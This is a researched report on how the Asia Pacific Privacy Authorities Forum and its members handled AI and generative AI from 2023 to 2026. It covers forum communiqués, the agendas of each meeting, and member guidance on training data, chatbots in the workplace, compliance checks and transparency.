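# The Asia Pacific Privacy Authorities Forum on AI and Generative AI, 2023 to 2026

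## What the APPA Forum is and how it writes a communiqué

The Asia Pacific Privacy Authorities (APPA) Forum, which dates from 1992, is a twice-yearly meeting of the public bodies that apply privacy law in countries, states and territories around the Pacific. At the end of each meeting, the members approve a communiqué, a public summary of its agenda. Generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images, sound or video, has become a regular subject at the meetings since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. The communiqués are the only public account of those discussions that the members approve together. They are guarded, partly because of the kind of body APPA is and partly because of how members write them.

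### Privacy authorities and generative AI

A privacy authority, also called a data protection authority, supervises a law on personal information. The eligibility rules in the Global Privacy Assembly's *Become a Member* give the core of the idea: an applicant must be a public entity, with a legal instrument behind it, that oversees legislation on personal data or privacy. (The Assembly, or GPA, is the worldwide association of these authorities.)

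In *Cross-Border Cooperation On Enforcement Matters*, Stewart (2005), then New Zealand's assistant privacy commissioner, divided privacy authorities into specialists and generalists. The privacy commissioners of Australia, Canada, Hong Kong and New Zealand are specialists, with formal independence and powers to handle complaints or enforce the law. The US Federal Trade Commission is a generalist. It enforces some privacy rules, such as those on credit reporting, and pursues businesses that mislead people about privacy, as part of a much wider job. APPA has had both kinds as members.

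Authorities also publish guidance for organisations before any wrongdoing has occurred. Wong (2025) described this work at Singapore's authority as "setting clear expectations of what 'good' looks like" in *Keynote Address by Deputy Commissioner, Denise Wong, at IAPP Asia 2025*, and offered companies a free starter kit for testing the safety of generative AI.

A privacy law can apply to AI without mentioning it. Such laws typically govern whether an organisation may collect information about an identifiable person, what it may do with that information, how accurate and secure it must keep it, and whether the person can see and correct it. Generative AI first raises these questions in training. Developers train a language model on enormous quantities of text, much of it gathered by data scraping, the automated copying of websites. That text contains personal information such as names, work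 histories and arguments on forums. Most of the people in it never agreed to this use and have no way of knowing about it. Correction is also difficult because a trained model has no entry for each person that the developer could find and delete, yet it can sometimes reproduce passages of its training text word for word.

Personal data can also reach an AI company through prompts. An employee who pastes a customer's letter into a chatbot for a summary gives the customer's details to another company, perhaps in another country, which may keep them or train models on them. Hong Kong's authority, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner for Personal Data (PCPD), wrote a checklist on employees' use of generative AI and took it to the 63rd forum, according to PCPD's *Telling a Good China Story Telling a Good Hong Kong Story* (2025).

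A model's outputs can also be information about an identifiable person. A language model can generate a plausible but false criminal record for a real person. An image or voice model can produce a deepfake, a realistic fabricated picture or recording of someone. In both cases, the person may have had no dealings with the company that made the model.

The company is often abroad as well. Stewart, who was thinking of online shopping, described a customer who deals with a business in another economy and cannot tell which regulator should hear the complaint. Secrecy provisions in the regulators' statutes also make it hard for them to share case papers. Both problems arise with chatbots too, and they are a large part of the reason these authorities want to meet.

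### Origins and members

*Privacy Commissioner gatherings* (Stewart, 1997) describes how Australia's federal commissioner started twice-yearly meetings with state authorities, which New Zealand joined in 1992. The group then became PANZA, for Privacy Agencies of New Zealand and Australia. Its meetings usually lasted a day and drew six to 20 people, mainly so that agencies could tell each other what they were doing. APPA also gives 1992 as its founding year, and the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) describes itself as a founding member on its *International networks* page, so PANZA is very probably the same body under an earlier name. By the time of Stewart's 2005 article, Hong Kong and Korea were attending and the name had become PANZA+.

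The OAIC now describes APPA's purpose as forming partnerships and exchanging ideas about privacy regulation, emerging risks and the handling of enquiries and complaints. This is much like PANZA's purpose, but APPA has more members.

Mexico, the United States and Queensland joined APPA in 2010, according to the International Association of Privacy Professionals' notice *APPA forum ends, new members welcomed* (2010). Singapore became the seventeenth member in December 2014. At the same meeting, members set up a task force to consider widening the membership and adding a role as "a catalyst for privacy in the region" to APPA's objectives, according to Asia Pacific Privacy Authorities' *42nd APPA Forum Communique* (2014). Japan joined in June 2016 after two years as an observer. Malaysia became the twenty-first member in June 2024, and Thailand joined in November 2025.

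An authority can qualify through accreditation to the Global Privacy Assembly (GPA) or through membership of one of several cross-border enforcement networks, according to the GPA's *Regional networks*. The forum's geography is loose enough that Colombia and Peru have taken part. Australian states and the Canadian province of British Columbia have also taken part, each with its own seat beside the national regulator. The Future of Privacy Forum (2024), a think tank, studied the strategies of privacy authorities in ten Asia-Pacific jurisdictions. Nine of the ten appear on at least one attendance list from the 60th, 61st, 63rd and 64th forums. The exception is mainland China, although Hong Kong and Macao appear on all four lists.

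APPA has also lost a prominent participant, Mexico's privacy authority (the INAI), which hosted the 59th forum in June 2023. Less than eighteen months later, the Mexican Senate approved a constitutional reform that dissolved the INAI and six other autonomous bodies. Two Mexican lawyers, Renata Bueron and Iván García, wrote for the IAPP that a government bill would give the INAI's powers over private companies to the Ministry of Anticorruption and Good Governance, which is part of the executive and lacks the INAI's financial independence. They called the loss of an autonomous authority "undoubtedly a setback".

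Fewer authorities attend a given meeting than the membership figures suggest. The communiqué of the 61st forum, in June 2024, puts attendance at 20 members, but it lists Victoria's office twice, so the real figure seems to be 19. A year later, 14 jurisdictions attended the 63rd forum, according to *New Zealand hosts Asia Pacific privacy regulators* (Office of the Privacy Commissioner, New Zealand, 2025). The same 14 and Thailand attended the 64th. Mexico and Malaysia attended neither of these two meetings, and California's was the only American authority at either.

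### What APPA can and cannot do

APPA cannot bind anyone. Its members' powers come from their own statutes, and its meetings do not add to them. *Regional Associations of Data Protection Authorities* (2022), a briefing by Canada's federal authority, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, states that APPA also "does not adopt common policy positions nor does it issue resolutions". APPA refrains from both by custom, whereas the GPA, to which most APPA members also belong, does adopt resolutions.

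*Asia-Pacific Region at the Privacy Crossroads* (2008), a survey by the consultancy Galexia, described APPA as growing in importance but still mainly a place for existing regulators to discuss administrative matters, with no significant role in promoting new regulation.

That judgement now needs some qualification, because members do produce some work together on a small scale. They run an annual Privacy Awareness Week. In July 2025, authorities from Hong Kong, Macao and seven other jurisdictions, most of them in the region, approved a beginner's guide to anonymising personal data (MLex, *Hong Kong, Asia Pacific privacy regulators approve guide on data anonymization*, 2025). Such a guide advises organisations and leaves each authority free to enforce its own law.

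The forum's secretariat keeps the website and, in recent practice, also chairs the Governance Committee, which reports to members at each forum. British Columbia's privacy commissioner ran the secretariat from 2016. The Office of the Information Commissioner Queensland's *The 61st APPA Forum* (2024) shows that members at that forum nominated Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission to take over. By the 64th forum, Singapore was reporting as both secretariat and committee chair.

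Two working groups report at each meeting, one on communications, chaired by Macao, and one on technology, chaired by Singapore. Members established the technology group in 2010, and Hong Kong led it until 2019. Its subjects have changed with current concerns, from search engines and the "right to be forgotten" in 2014 to anonymisation in late 2023. New Zealand spoke at the 60th forum about the future of a third group, on comparative privacy statistics, but the communiqués of the 61st and 64th mention only the other two. A newer group, on the illegal distribution of personal information, may join them. Korea's authority announced it at the 65th forum, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Asia-Pacific data protection authorities launched working group on illegal distribution* (2026).

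### From agenda to communiqué

Members take turns hosting the forum. According to New Zealand, one forum each year is virtual and the other is in person. Macao's Personal Data Protection Bureau hosted the 64th forum on 24 and 25 November 2025, combining both formats. Asia Pacific Privacy Authorities' *APPA 64 Communique* (2025) describes the order of business in enough detail to show how the communiqué itself was written.

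The first morning was for members only. Joana Io, a department head at the Bureau, opened the meeting, and members approved the minutes of the previous forum. Singapore gave its update as secretariat and committee chair, and the two working groups reported. Next came the jurisdiction reports, which cover recent law, guidance and enforcement in each authority's jurisdiction, usually over six months. At the 60th forum, these reports were also the basis for a moderated discussion, according to the Office of the Information Commissioner Queensland's *The 60th APPA Forum* (2023). The Macao communiqué reduces the jurisdiction reports to a few themes, including "AI Governance and Emerging Technology Risks".

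At the end of that members-only session, the members discussed the draft communiqué. Most of the forum had not happened yet.

The afternoon began with a discussion of what AI and other new technologies mean for privacy authorities, then moved on to cross-border data transfers. This part was closed, but observers from other data protection authorities could attend. An open session with academics and companies followed; the guest list includes a legal director from Huawei's consumer business. On the second day, members heard from the GPA and other international networks and held sessions on data protection by design, young people's privacy and public awareness. They approved the draft for release after these sessions and the announcement that Hong Kong would host next.

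So the draft that members discussed on the first day could report what happened that morning, but its account of everything later had to rely on the programme. Someone may well have added to it overnight, but any additions were modest, because much of the published version reads like a programme put into the past tense. For the closed discussion on AI, it gives only the title, the moderator and one sentence of content, which says that members have often highlighted the challenges and roles of authorities in the digital era. Macao's timetable was not unusual. At the 60th forum, in Sydney, members also discussed the draft on the first day, though at the end of the day, and approved it on the second.

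The communiqués of the 60th, 61st and 64th forums do not name a drafter or state whether approval requires a vote, unanimity or only the absence of objections. The difference may be small in practice. A communiqué has no legal force, so members gain little by overriding a colleague's objection to a sentence, and it is easier to remove the sentence. Fifteen authorities, each with its own laws, can more easily agree that they discussed AI governance than agree on whether scraping the web for training data is lawful.

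There is also a professional reason for leaving names out. Stewart's 1997 article explained that commissioners valued meetings where they could "let their guard down" because a careless remark in public might look like a hint about how they would rule on a live complaint. This concern is fairly strong for AI, where a regulator may be investigating the company under discussion. The forum keeps minutes separately from the communiqué, and members approve them at the following meeting.

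A communiqué doesn't have to be a bare list. The *55th APPA Forum Communiqué* (2021), which followed a three-day forum chaired by Korea, runs to twelve pages and takes positions of a sort. It says, for instance, that an effective pandemic response needs sensitive health data and that appropriate safeguards must protect that data. The 2014 communiqué commits the forum to keep examining the right to be forgotten. Members can evidently agree on substantive statements when they want to, although hardly anyone in the room would have opposed these.

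A mention of AI in a communiqué is therefore good evidence that members discussed it, but very weak evidence that they agreed on anything. The press releases that individual authorities publish afterwards can be much more detailed. PCPD's *Privacy Commissioner’s Office Hosts the 65th Asia Pacific Privacy Authorities Forum* (2026) names the two commissioners who led a roundtable on agentic AI (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction) and gives the question they put to it, whether existing privacy frameworks are sufficient. It does not give anyone's answer. A press release is also one authority's account, which leads with its own officials' presentations and which the other members have not approved.

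## AI at the forums from Mexico City to Hong Kong

APPA met seven times between June 2023 and June 2026, and AI came up at every meeting. After the first meeting, New Zealand's authority reported that regulators had warned AI companies to obey existing privacy law. At the seventh, regulators discussed whether existing privacy frameworks are enough for agentic AI.

The evidence for the forums in between is uneven. The full communiqués of the 60th, 61st and 64th are available, and none contains the words "generative AI". Queensland's commissioner posted the first two without labelling them communiqués, but part of the text for the 60th also appears in OVIC's *60th Asia Pacific Privacy Authorities forum discusses privacy, regulation, enforcement and more*, a notice from Victoria's commissioner that directs readers to the communiqué. No full text turned up for the 59th, 62nd, 63rd or 65th, though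 the Japanese government's open-data catalogue lists an English copy of the 65th, e-Gov Data Portal's *資料1-2 第65回アジア太平洋プライバシー機関(APPA)フォーラムコミュニケ(英語)* (2026), and has similar entries for the 62nd and 63rd. The main evidence for those four forums is press releases from authorities that attended.

| Forum | Date | Host | Members attending | AI items | "Generative AI" in the communiqué? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
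| 59th | Early June 2023 | Mexico (Mexico City) | No figure found | "On notice" message, in New Zealand's account | Full text not found |
| 60th | 30 November to 1 December 2023 | Australia (Sydney) | 18 stated, 17 listed | One of seven themes; optional event on AI afterwards | No |
| 61st | 19–20 June 2024 | British Columbia (online) | 20 stated, 19 listed | AI at work; synthetic data; Hong Kong's AI framework | No |
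| 62nd | 26–27 November 2024 | Japan (Tokyo) | 17 | Panel on governing AI and emerging technologies; side events | Full text not found |
| 63rd | 11–12 June 2025 | New Zealand (online) | 14 | AI among the main themes | Full text not found |
| 64th | 24–25 November 2025 | Macao (in person and online) | 15 | Role of privacy authorities in the age of AI; open session with industry and academics | No |
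| 65th | 16–17 June 2026 | Hong Kong | No figure found; over 100 individuals | Roundtable on agentic AI; open summit | Full text not found |

The Sydney list also names Victoria's office twice, so the stated figure is probably one too high.

### The warning from Mexico City

The 59th forum took place about six months after the release of ChatGPT. A week later, New Zealand's Office of the Privacy Commissioner reported that regulators at the meeting had put technology companies and the organisations using their products "on notice". The regulators wanted public and private bodies to comply with existing law when they used AI, and they wanted more cross-border cooperation on AI.

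New Zealand's commissioner, Michael Webster, pointed out that his country's Privacy Act is technology neutral, so it covers AI without naming it. Someone harmed by an AI system's use of their information can complain to Webster's office in the usual way.

Webster also argued for enforcing existing law before writing new law. He expected that if regulators worked together to hold organisations to account across borders, potential users of AI would "pause and reflect" before adopting it, giving policymakers more time to decide whether AI needs new regulation and of what kind. The argument depends heavily on that cooperation, because a company has little reason to pause unless it thinks a regulator can take action against it, which is doubtful when the company is abroad.

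It is also unclear who gave this warning. The New Zealand release attributes it to "privacy regulators", quotes only Webster and mentions no joint statement. APPA does not adopt common policy positions, so most likely several people at the meeting said something like this and New Zealand chose to publicise it. The missing communiqué would help show whether the members ever jointly put the warning in writing.

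The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's account of the same meeting, *OPC participates in meeting of Asia Pacific Privacy Authorities* (2023), does not mention AI. It covers the use of personal data to find barriers facing disadvantaged groups, employee surveillance, and an investigation into the retailer Home Depot. The company had collected customers' email addresses to send them receipts, then shared the information with Facebook's parent company, Meta, without telling the customers.

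The two accounts are compatible, because Canada's mostly lists what Canadian officials did in Mexico City. It does suggest that AI was not the only topic, or even the most memorable one for everyone there. The Home Depot case is a fair example of what Webster meant by existing law. A company that trains a model on information its customers gave for another purpose faces much the same question about undisclosed reuse.

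### Sydney and the online meeting of 2024

By the 60th forum, in Sydney, AI was one of seven key themes, listed last after subjects such as data breaches, biometrics (the use of faces, fingerprints and other bodily features to identify people) and children's privacy. Members discussed AI governance in their jurisdiction reports, but none of the sessions that the Office of the Information Commissioner Queensland describes was about AI. The main panel covered how privacy regulators cooperate with other regulators in digital markets, and later presentations were about privacy guidance in New Zealand, government access to cross-border data, and children.

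The only event devoted to AI was optional. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL), a think tank, held "Cracking the AI Code" after the formal business, for the rest of the second day. The audience included regulators, companies, academics, civil society groups and government officials. Regulators could therefore hear from AI companies without making them part of the forum.

The 61st forum, which British Columbia hosted online in June 2024, was the first of the seven with documented sessions on AI in the main programme, and it had several. Members watched a recorded talk on AI and the workplace by Keith Sonderling, a commissioner at the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law. Software that ranks job applicants processes their personal information and may also treat some groups of them unfairly, so the same product can concern both privacy and employment discrimination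 regulators. British Columbia had already shown an interest in the subject by organising the panel on employee surveillance in Mexico City.

On the second day, Khaled El Emam, a professor at the University of Ottawa, led a panel on AI and synthetic data, which are artificial records that imitate real ones. A hospital might fit a model to its patients' files and then have the model generate new files with similar patterns of age, illness and treatment. Researchers could study these without opening a real patient's file. The artificial files must resemble the originals closely enough to be useful for research, but if they are too close, a patient with a rare condition may reappear almost unchanged. The communiqué does not record what the panel concluded about how close they should be.

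Synthetic data often come from generative models, so the subject was close to generative AI even though the communiqué does not use the term. A presentation by Hong Kong's authority was closer still. In the Office of the Information Commissioner Queensland's text, it is a single sentence with the title of a new framework on AI and personal data. According to PCPD's *Telling a Good Hong Kong Story* (2024), the framework gives advice to organisations that buy and use AI, "including generative AI". Members therefore did hear about generative AI in June 2024, and the absence of the phrase from a communiqué is poor evidence that nobody discussed it. (PCPD dates the meeting a day later than the host does, presumably because an afternoon in British Columbia is the next morning in Hong Kong.)

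### Tokyo, inside and outside the forum

In Tokyo in November 2024, Hong Kong's commissioner, Ada Chung, joined regulators and academics from California, Japan, Korea and Singapore on a panel on AI governance, "Governance of AI and Emerging Technologies in the Asia Pacific Region". They discussed how the governance of AI interacts with the protection of personal data, according to PCPD's *Telling a Good Hong Kong Story* (2024), a November release with the same title as the one from June. This question matters to privacy authorities because a government may give AI policy to a different ministry or a new agency, and the privacy regulator then has to work out which problems are still its own. The release does not report how the panellists answered this question.

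The communiqué apparently gave no more detail. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner Dufresne concludes participation at the 62nd Asia Pacific Privacy Authorities Forum* (2024) attributes one shared conclusion to it, that members "acknowledged the need for proactive approaches to privacy regulation" and had exchanged ideas about cooperation. The same sentence appears in OIC Queensland's *OIC presents at the 62nd APPA Forum* (2024) and, word for word, in the text from Sydney a year earlier.

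Much more is public about a symposium held in Tokyo on the evening before the forum. The Future of Privacy Forum, which had just published a study of Asia-Pacific regulators, held it with the support of Japan's privacy authority. The symposium lasted two and a half hours and took place on 25 November, according to the event notice, Future of Privacy Forum's *Japan Privacy Symposium* (2024). The think tank's later write-up gives the date as 15 November, which looks like a mistake.

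That write-up, Future of Privacy Forum's *Insights from the Second Japan Privacy Symposium*, reports what individual regulators said:

- Philippe Dufresne, Canada's commissioner, named generative AI as one of the technologies "changing the landscape". He thought AI could also help against deepfakes, and wanted to work on synthetic media with other regulators, including those responsible for competition.
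- Ashkan Soltani, who then ran California's privacy agency, said that "there is no AI without PI", meaning personal information. His agency was writing rules on automated decisions and on the risk assessments that companies would have to carry out, including when they deploy AI tools.
- Thienchai Na Nakorn, chairman of Thailand's authority, had a working group studying how AI affects the country's data protection law. Future guidelines might require developers to anonymise personal data before training on it.

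If Thailand's position had become a rule, it would have mattered a good deal to developers, because anonymising text from the open web is very hard. But Thienchai presented it only as a possibility, and Thailand was not yet an APPA member.

The think tank also presented its findings on regulators' priorities at the symposium. Seven of the ten authorities in its study treated AI governance as a priority, compared with nine for cybersecurity and data breaches and eight for cross-border transfers. AI was thus a common concern in the region in 2024 but not the leading one, which fits the forums' agendas up to that point.

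CIPL also held a panel in Tokyo on what privacy authorities should do about AI oversight. Dufresne told the audience that developers and providers of generative AI should build privacy into new products from the design stage. In the available accounts of the Tokyo meeting, generative AI comes up only at these side events, probably because a commissioner at a think tank's event speaks for only one office.

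Staff of the Future of Privacy Forum also spoke in closed and public sessions of the forum itself. One of them, Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna, vice-president for global privacy, moderated a session on AI governance and regulation, which may have been the panel that Chung joined.

### A quieter meeting, then Macao

AI's role at the 63rd forum, held online in June 2025, is the hardest to assess. PCPD lists AI and emerging technologies first among the forum's main themes, and Hong Kong's officials presented their checklist for employees and the results of compliance checks on organisations using AI. But *New Zealand hosts Asia Pacific Privacy Authorities virtual forum*, in the trade publication The Lawyer Mag, picks out sessions on other subjects from the communiqué, including a discussion of biometrics in shops and public places on the first day and one on data breach notification on the second.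 The biometrics discussion probably involved AI under another name, since the facial recognition systems that shops use to spot known offenders rely on machine learning.

Webster chaired the meeting, and his tone had changed since Mexico City. In 2023 he had welcomed the chance for regulators to take "a united stance" on AI. In 2025 he called AI and biometrics "global privacy disruptors", said there were "several different approaches" to managing the problems they raise, and described the forum's value as learning from one another's experience (Office of the Privacy Commissioner, New Zealand, 2025). Two press releases are limited evidence, but his 2025 description is closer to what APPA does.

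The Macao forum in November 2025 covered AI more extensively than any earlier meeting whose communiqué is available. AI was a theme of the jurisdiction reports and the subject of a closed discussion on the role of privacy authorities. Members also cited it as one reason for a session on young people's privacy, where they noted that protection is inconsistent across jurisdictions. The GPA's working group on ethics and data protection in AI, which was not among the bodies that reported to the 60th or 61st forums, also gave an update.

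In Macao, the formal programme also included an open session where companies and academics from mainland China and the Greater Bay Area (Hong Kong, Macao and nine nearby mainland cities) gave their views on AI. In the communiqué, Asia Pacific Privacy Authorities said they hoped such exchanges would help regulators find "the best balance" between compliance with the law and support for new technology.

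There is a decent case for the practice, since regulators need to know how systems work and the people who build them know best. The risk is that regulators hear mainly from those they regulate. The four outside guests in Macao were a narrow group. Three were academics at universities in mainland China or Macao, and the fourth, Allen Ting of Huawei, had once worked for Hong Kong's privacy authority. The guest list includes no civil society group or American AI developer. CIPL's event in Sydney, which was not part of the forum, had drawn a broader audience.

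### Agentic AI in Hong Kong

Hong Kong went further in opening the forum to outsiders. On 16 June 2026 its authority held a privacy summit for more than 400 people, which was both an open session of the 65th forum and a celebration of the authority's thirtieth anniversary. Dufresne, by then also chair of the GPA, gave a keynote by video on privacy in the age of AI. According to PCPD (2026), one panel had officials from Canada, Korea and Singapore, and another had two law professors and a partner at the firm Reed Smith. One of the professors, Hong Yanqing, had been a guest in Macao.

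The regulators' discussion of agentic AI began with talks by two experts, one on its privacy risks and one on how China regulates emerging AI technologies. Chung and Singapore's commissioner, Denise Wong, then led the roundtable on whether existing privacy frameworks are adequate.

An example shows why regulators might doubt it. Suppose a woman asks an AI agent to book a family holiday and gives it access to her email. While looking for passport numbers, the agent finds a message in which her brother mentions an illness, and it tells an airline about the illness as a request for assistance. Privacy laws generally require an organisation to know why it is collecting information and to collect no more than it needs for that purpose, but nobody decided beforehand to use the brother's message. He has no relationship with the company that runs the agent and may never find out that his information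 was shared. It is also hard to say who is responsible, because the woman chose the task, one company built the model, and another may have connected it to her email.

Many of the privacy problems with a chatbot concern what goes into the model and what text comes out. An agent also makes a chain of disclosures to third parties, quickly and with little supervision.

The opposite view is that existing law is sufficient. A company chooses to offer an agent, so a technology-neutral statute can hold the company responsible for the agent's foreseeable disclosures, just as it would for those of a careless employee. This is Webster's 2023 argument applied to a newer product. The argument is persuasive about whether the law applies but less so about whether it works, because a regulator may have to reconstruct dozens of automated steps across several companies to find out what went wrong.

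The question in Hong Kong was consistent with the warning in Mexico City. A law can apply to a technology and still protect people from it poorly, and Webster had left open whether AI would need new rules. But in Hong Kong regulators put the adequacy of their own frameworks on the agenda, whereas the public message in 2023 had concerned the conduct of companies.

The shift from generative to agentic AI appears almost entirely in individual authorities' publications. New Zealand's 2023 release mentions Webster's expectations for the use of generative AI, and Hong Kong's 2024 and 2025 releases describe guidance on it. Agentic AI first appears in PCPD's account of the 65th forum, which lists "the governance of AI, including agentic AI" among the main themes. PCPD hosted the forum and co-led the roundtable, so it had reason to give the subject prominence. It also continued to address generative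 AI, presenting a toolkit on deepfakes for schools and parents at the same forum.

Clement Woo, a member of the Hong Kong government and not a privacy regulator, made the most ambitious statement in Hong Kong. He told the opening session that regulators could sufficiently reduce privacy risks "only through better alignment on regulatory and enforcement approaches", and he described the forum as a place to devise common standards. None of the available communiqués goes that far on AI.

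Based on the timing of the forums in the previous three years, a 66th was due around the end of November 2026. No report of one had surfaced by early December, and PCPD did not name the next host in its account of the Hong Kong meeting.

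## What members' guidance said about training data, transparency, accuracy and children

None of the available communiqués takes a position on using personal data for training, on telling people about AI or on false outputs. The Macao communiqué has one substantive sentence about children. The practical advice is in documents that members presented at the forums or published around the same time.

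Most of the members' guidance comes from Hong Kong, which presented a model framework for organisations that buy AI (61st forum), a checklist for employers and the results of compliance checks (63rd), and a toolkit on deepfakes for schools and parents (65th). New Zealand's commissioner, Michael Webster, first issued expectations on generative AI on 25 May 2023, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Privacy Commissioner outlines expectations around AI use* (2023). He updated them on 15 June, shortly after the Mexico City forum. Singapore's advisory guidelines of July 2026 are the newest.

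All of this guidance is advisory, so an organisation that ignores a recommendation breaks privacy law only if it also breaches the underlying statute.

In *Navigating Governance Frameworks for Generative AI Systems in the Asia-Pacific*, Paulger (2024) compared generative AI governance in Australia, China, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. Policymakers in all five named factual errors, lack of transparency and inappropriate use of personal data among the risks. Most preferred to respond with voluntary guidance, but China had enacted binding rules. The study did not cover New Zealand or Hong Kong, whose guidance also differs more on remedies than on risks.

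### Personal data in training

PCPD's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is the framework from the 61st forum. Training in the framework mostly means customisation, because PCPD refers organisations that build their own models to its 2021 guidance. A company might fine-tune a ready-made model by training it further on the company's own records, or ground it by connecting it to documents it can use when answering.

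Under Hong Kong's privacy ordinance, an organisation may collect only as much personal data as it needs, and it may not use the data for an unrelated new purpose without the person's express and voluntary consent. If it anonymises the data first, it does not need consent, because anonymised data are no longer personal data. Replacing names with codes is not enough if someone could still work out who the people are.

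PCPD gives the example of a fashion retailer customising a chatbot to recommend clothes. The retailer may need customers' past purchases and browsing histories to fine-tune the chatbot, but not their names or contact details.

The framework gives much less guidance on how the supplier trained the original model. It advises buyers to give "due consideration" to where the training data came from and whether the supplier obtained it legally. That is reasonable, but a small retailer has little chance of finding out what a large AI company copied from the web.

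Webster's guidance is also for organisations that use AI tools. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* lists the collection, transparency and accuracy of training data among the risks. It strongly cautions against training on sensitive or confidential data, but does not explain when the law permits training on other personal data.

Singapore's guidelines are more direct about scraping. Koek and Curatella (2026) explain in *FPF at the Singapore Data Festival 2026* that the "Publicly Available Exception" in Singapore's privacy law, which allows collection without consent, applies to data that a company scrapes from the web. When a company needs consent to train a model, it must tell people specifically about the AI use. According to Baker McKenzie (2026), a general notice that the company may use their data for "new product development" is not enough for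 large-scale training or fine-tuning. The firm adds that the guidelines are advisory but interpret binding duties.

A developer in Singapore may therefore find it easier to train on a stranger's public blog than on its own customers' support messages. This has some logic, since the customers wrote privately to get help and the blogger chose to publish. But the blogger may have published years before anyone trained chatbots on blogs, and may never learn of the new use. Hong Kong's framework makes no comparable statement about scraping.

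There is no evidence that Singapore reported these guidelines to a forum. It published a draft on 2 June 2026 and took comments until 1 July, according to Rajah & Tann's *Navigating the Collection and Use of Personal Data in Generative AI Development* (2026), so the 65th forum, in Hong Kong, took place during the consultation. PCPD's account of the forum does not mention the draft, although Singapore's commissioner co-led the roundtable on agentic AI. Singapore may well have raised the draft in its jurisdiction report. The final version came out on 20 July, after the forum.

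### A customer's file in a chatbot

Suppose an employee of an insurance broker is short of time and pastes a customer's claim file, including her address and a letter from her doctor, into a public chatbot to get a one-page summary.

In New Zealand, a broker's employee should not enter a customer's details into a chatbot unless the provider has explicitly confirmed that it neither keeps nor discloses what users enter, or the employee has first removed everything that could identify the customer. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner also expects the broker to have asked beforehand whether it needs generative AI for the job, and its senior leaders to have approved the tool after considering the risks. The broker should also have completed a privacy impact assessment, a structured study of how a project could harm people's privacy, with feedback from affected communities, including Māori.

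Hong Kong's checklist has no such default ban. PCPD's *Privacy Commissioner's Office Publishes (1) Checklist on Guidelines* (2025) recommends that each employer decide which tools its staff may use, on which devices and for which tasks, and whether they may enter personal data. If the broker's policy forbids it, pasting the file is an "unauthorised input of personal data", which PCPD says employers should require staff to report as an AI incident. The policy should also set out the possible consequences for the employee. If the broker has approved the tool for customers' files, pasting the file may comply with the policy.

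Joanne Wong (2025), in *PCPD's Checklist on Guidelines for the Use of Generative AI by Employees*, advised employers to specify in their policies whether and how staff should anonymise personal data in an AI output, such as a summary, before reusing it. Staff should store and delete outputs according to the employer's normal rules.

The ordinance applies whatever the policy allows. As PCPD sets out its requirements, three of them bear on the pasted file:

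- **Purpose.** The customer supplied the file so that the broker could handle her claim. Summarising it for that claim is probably a related use, but letting the provider train a model on it probably is not.
- **Recipients.** When the broker collected the data, it had to tell her what kinds of organisation might receive them. PCPD gives an AI supplier as an example.
- **Security.** If the provider processes the file on the broker's behalf, the broker must use a contract or other means to protect it from unauthorised access or use.

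The security duty assumes that the provider is a data processor, which the ordinance defines as someone who handles data on another's behalf and not for its own purposes. A provider that trains its models on the file does not seem to fit that definition. If it does not, the broker has given a medical letter to an independent company.

New Zealand's rule is easier for employees to remember. Hong Kong's approach suits firms with a secure internal chatbot, but it depends on employers writing a policy. In its example of a law firm, the PCPD advises the firm to consider whether the chatbot runs on the firm's own premises or in the cloud, and then to caution staff against entering clients' data.

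### Compliance checks on 60 organisations

PCPD (2025) reported that nearly 70% of enterprises in its 2024 survey recognised significant privacy risks in using AI, but only 28% of those enterprises had an AI security policy.

Hong Kong presented its compliance checks at the 63rd forum. PCPD began these checks in February 2025 and examined 60 local organisations. Of these, 43 had at least 100 employees, 25 were in retail, beauty services or medical services, and four were government departments. According to PCPD's *The Privacy Commissioner's Office has Completed Compliance Checks on 60 Organisations* (2025), the checks covered whether the organisations complied with the ordinance when using AI and whether they followed the model framework. An earlier round, from August 2023 to February 2024, covered 28 organisations.

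PCPD repeated the exercise in 2026 and published the results in *The Privacy Commissioner's Office has Completed Compliance Checks on 60 Organisations* (2026), a month before the 65th forum.

| Number of organisations | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Used AI, out of 60 | 48 | 57 |
| Collected or used personal data through AI | 24 | 24 |
| Of those 24: tested AI systems before use | 23 | 23 |
| Of those 24: assessed the privacy impact before use | 20 | 19 |
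| Of those 24: gave staff training on AI | 18 | 20 |
| Of those 24: audited their use of AI regularly | 11 | 15 |
| Of those 24: mentioned AI in the notice given when collecting data | 7 | 7 |
| Of those 24: kept the personal data collected through AI | 19 | 7 |

PCPD found no breach of the ordinance in either year. This is mildly reassuring about the organisations it checked, but weak evidence about Hong Kong as a whole. PCPD did not explain in its 2025 findings how it chose the 60 organisations or how far it verified what they reported, and organisations have good reason to describe themselves favourably to their regulator.

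Part of the rise in AI use between 2025 and 2026 may be due to changes in the sample, which added sectors such as technology and accounting and included far fewer beauty businesses. The steep fall in organisations keeping personal data is even harder to interpret, because PCPD gave a breakdown of how organisations used and collected it only for 2026. That year, 13 of the 24 used personal data in AI systems without collecting any through them, so at most 11 had data collected this way to keep.

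All 24 organisations in the 2026 group allowed staff to use generative AI at work. Seventeen had a policy on it, and five of the other seven were planning one.

In the 2026 report, PCPD also advised organisations to give an AI agent only the minimum access it needs for a task and to be careful about installing add-ons. PCPD lists separate guidance on agentic AI from 2026.

### Telling people about AI

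The figure of seven out of 24 suggests a difference between Hong Kong and New Zealand. If a generative AI tool is likely to affect customers and their personal information, Webster expects the organisation to tell them how, when and why it uses the tool and how it is dealing with the privacy risks. It has to explain this in plain language before it collects any information.

Hong Kong's ordinance requires organisations to tell people why they are collecting data and who may receive it. All 24 organisations did so in 2025. Seventeen of them did not mention AI in these notices, but PCPD found no breach. Evidently, an organisation can at least sometimes meet this requirement without saying that AI will process the data.

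In the framework, PCPD also recommends that organisations disclose their use of AI "clearly and prominently" unless it is obvious. Where a system may significantly affect someone, they should provide a way to ask for an explanation or for human intervention where possible. There are exceptions. For example, a company using AI to detect fraud need not reveal which signs the system looks for, because customers could then avoid them.

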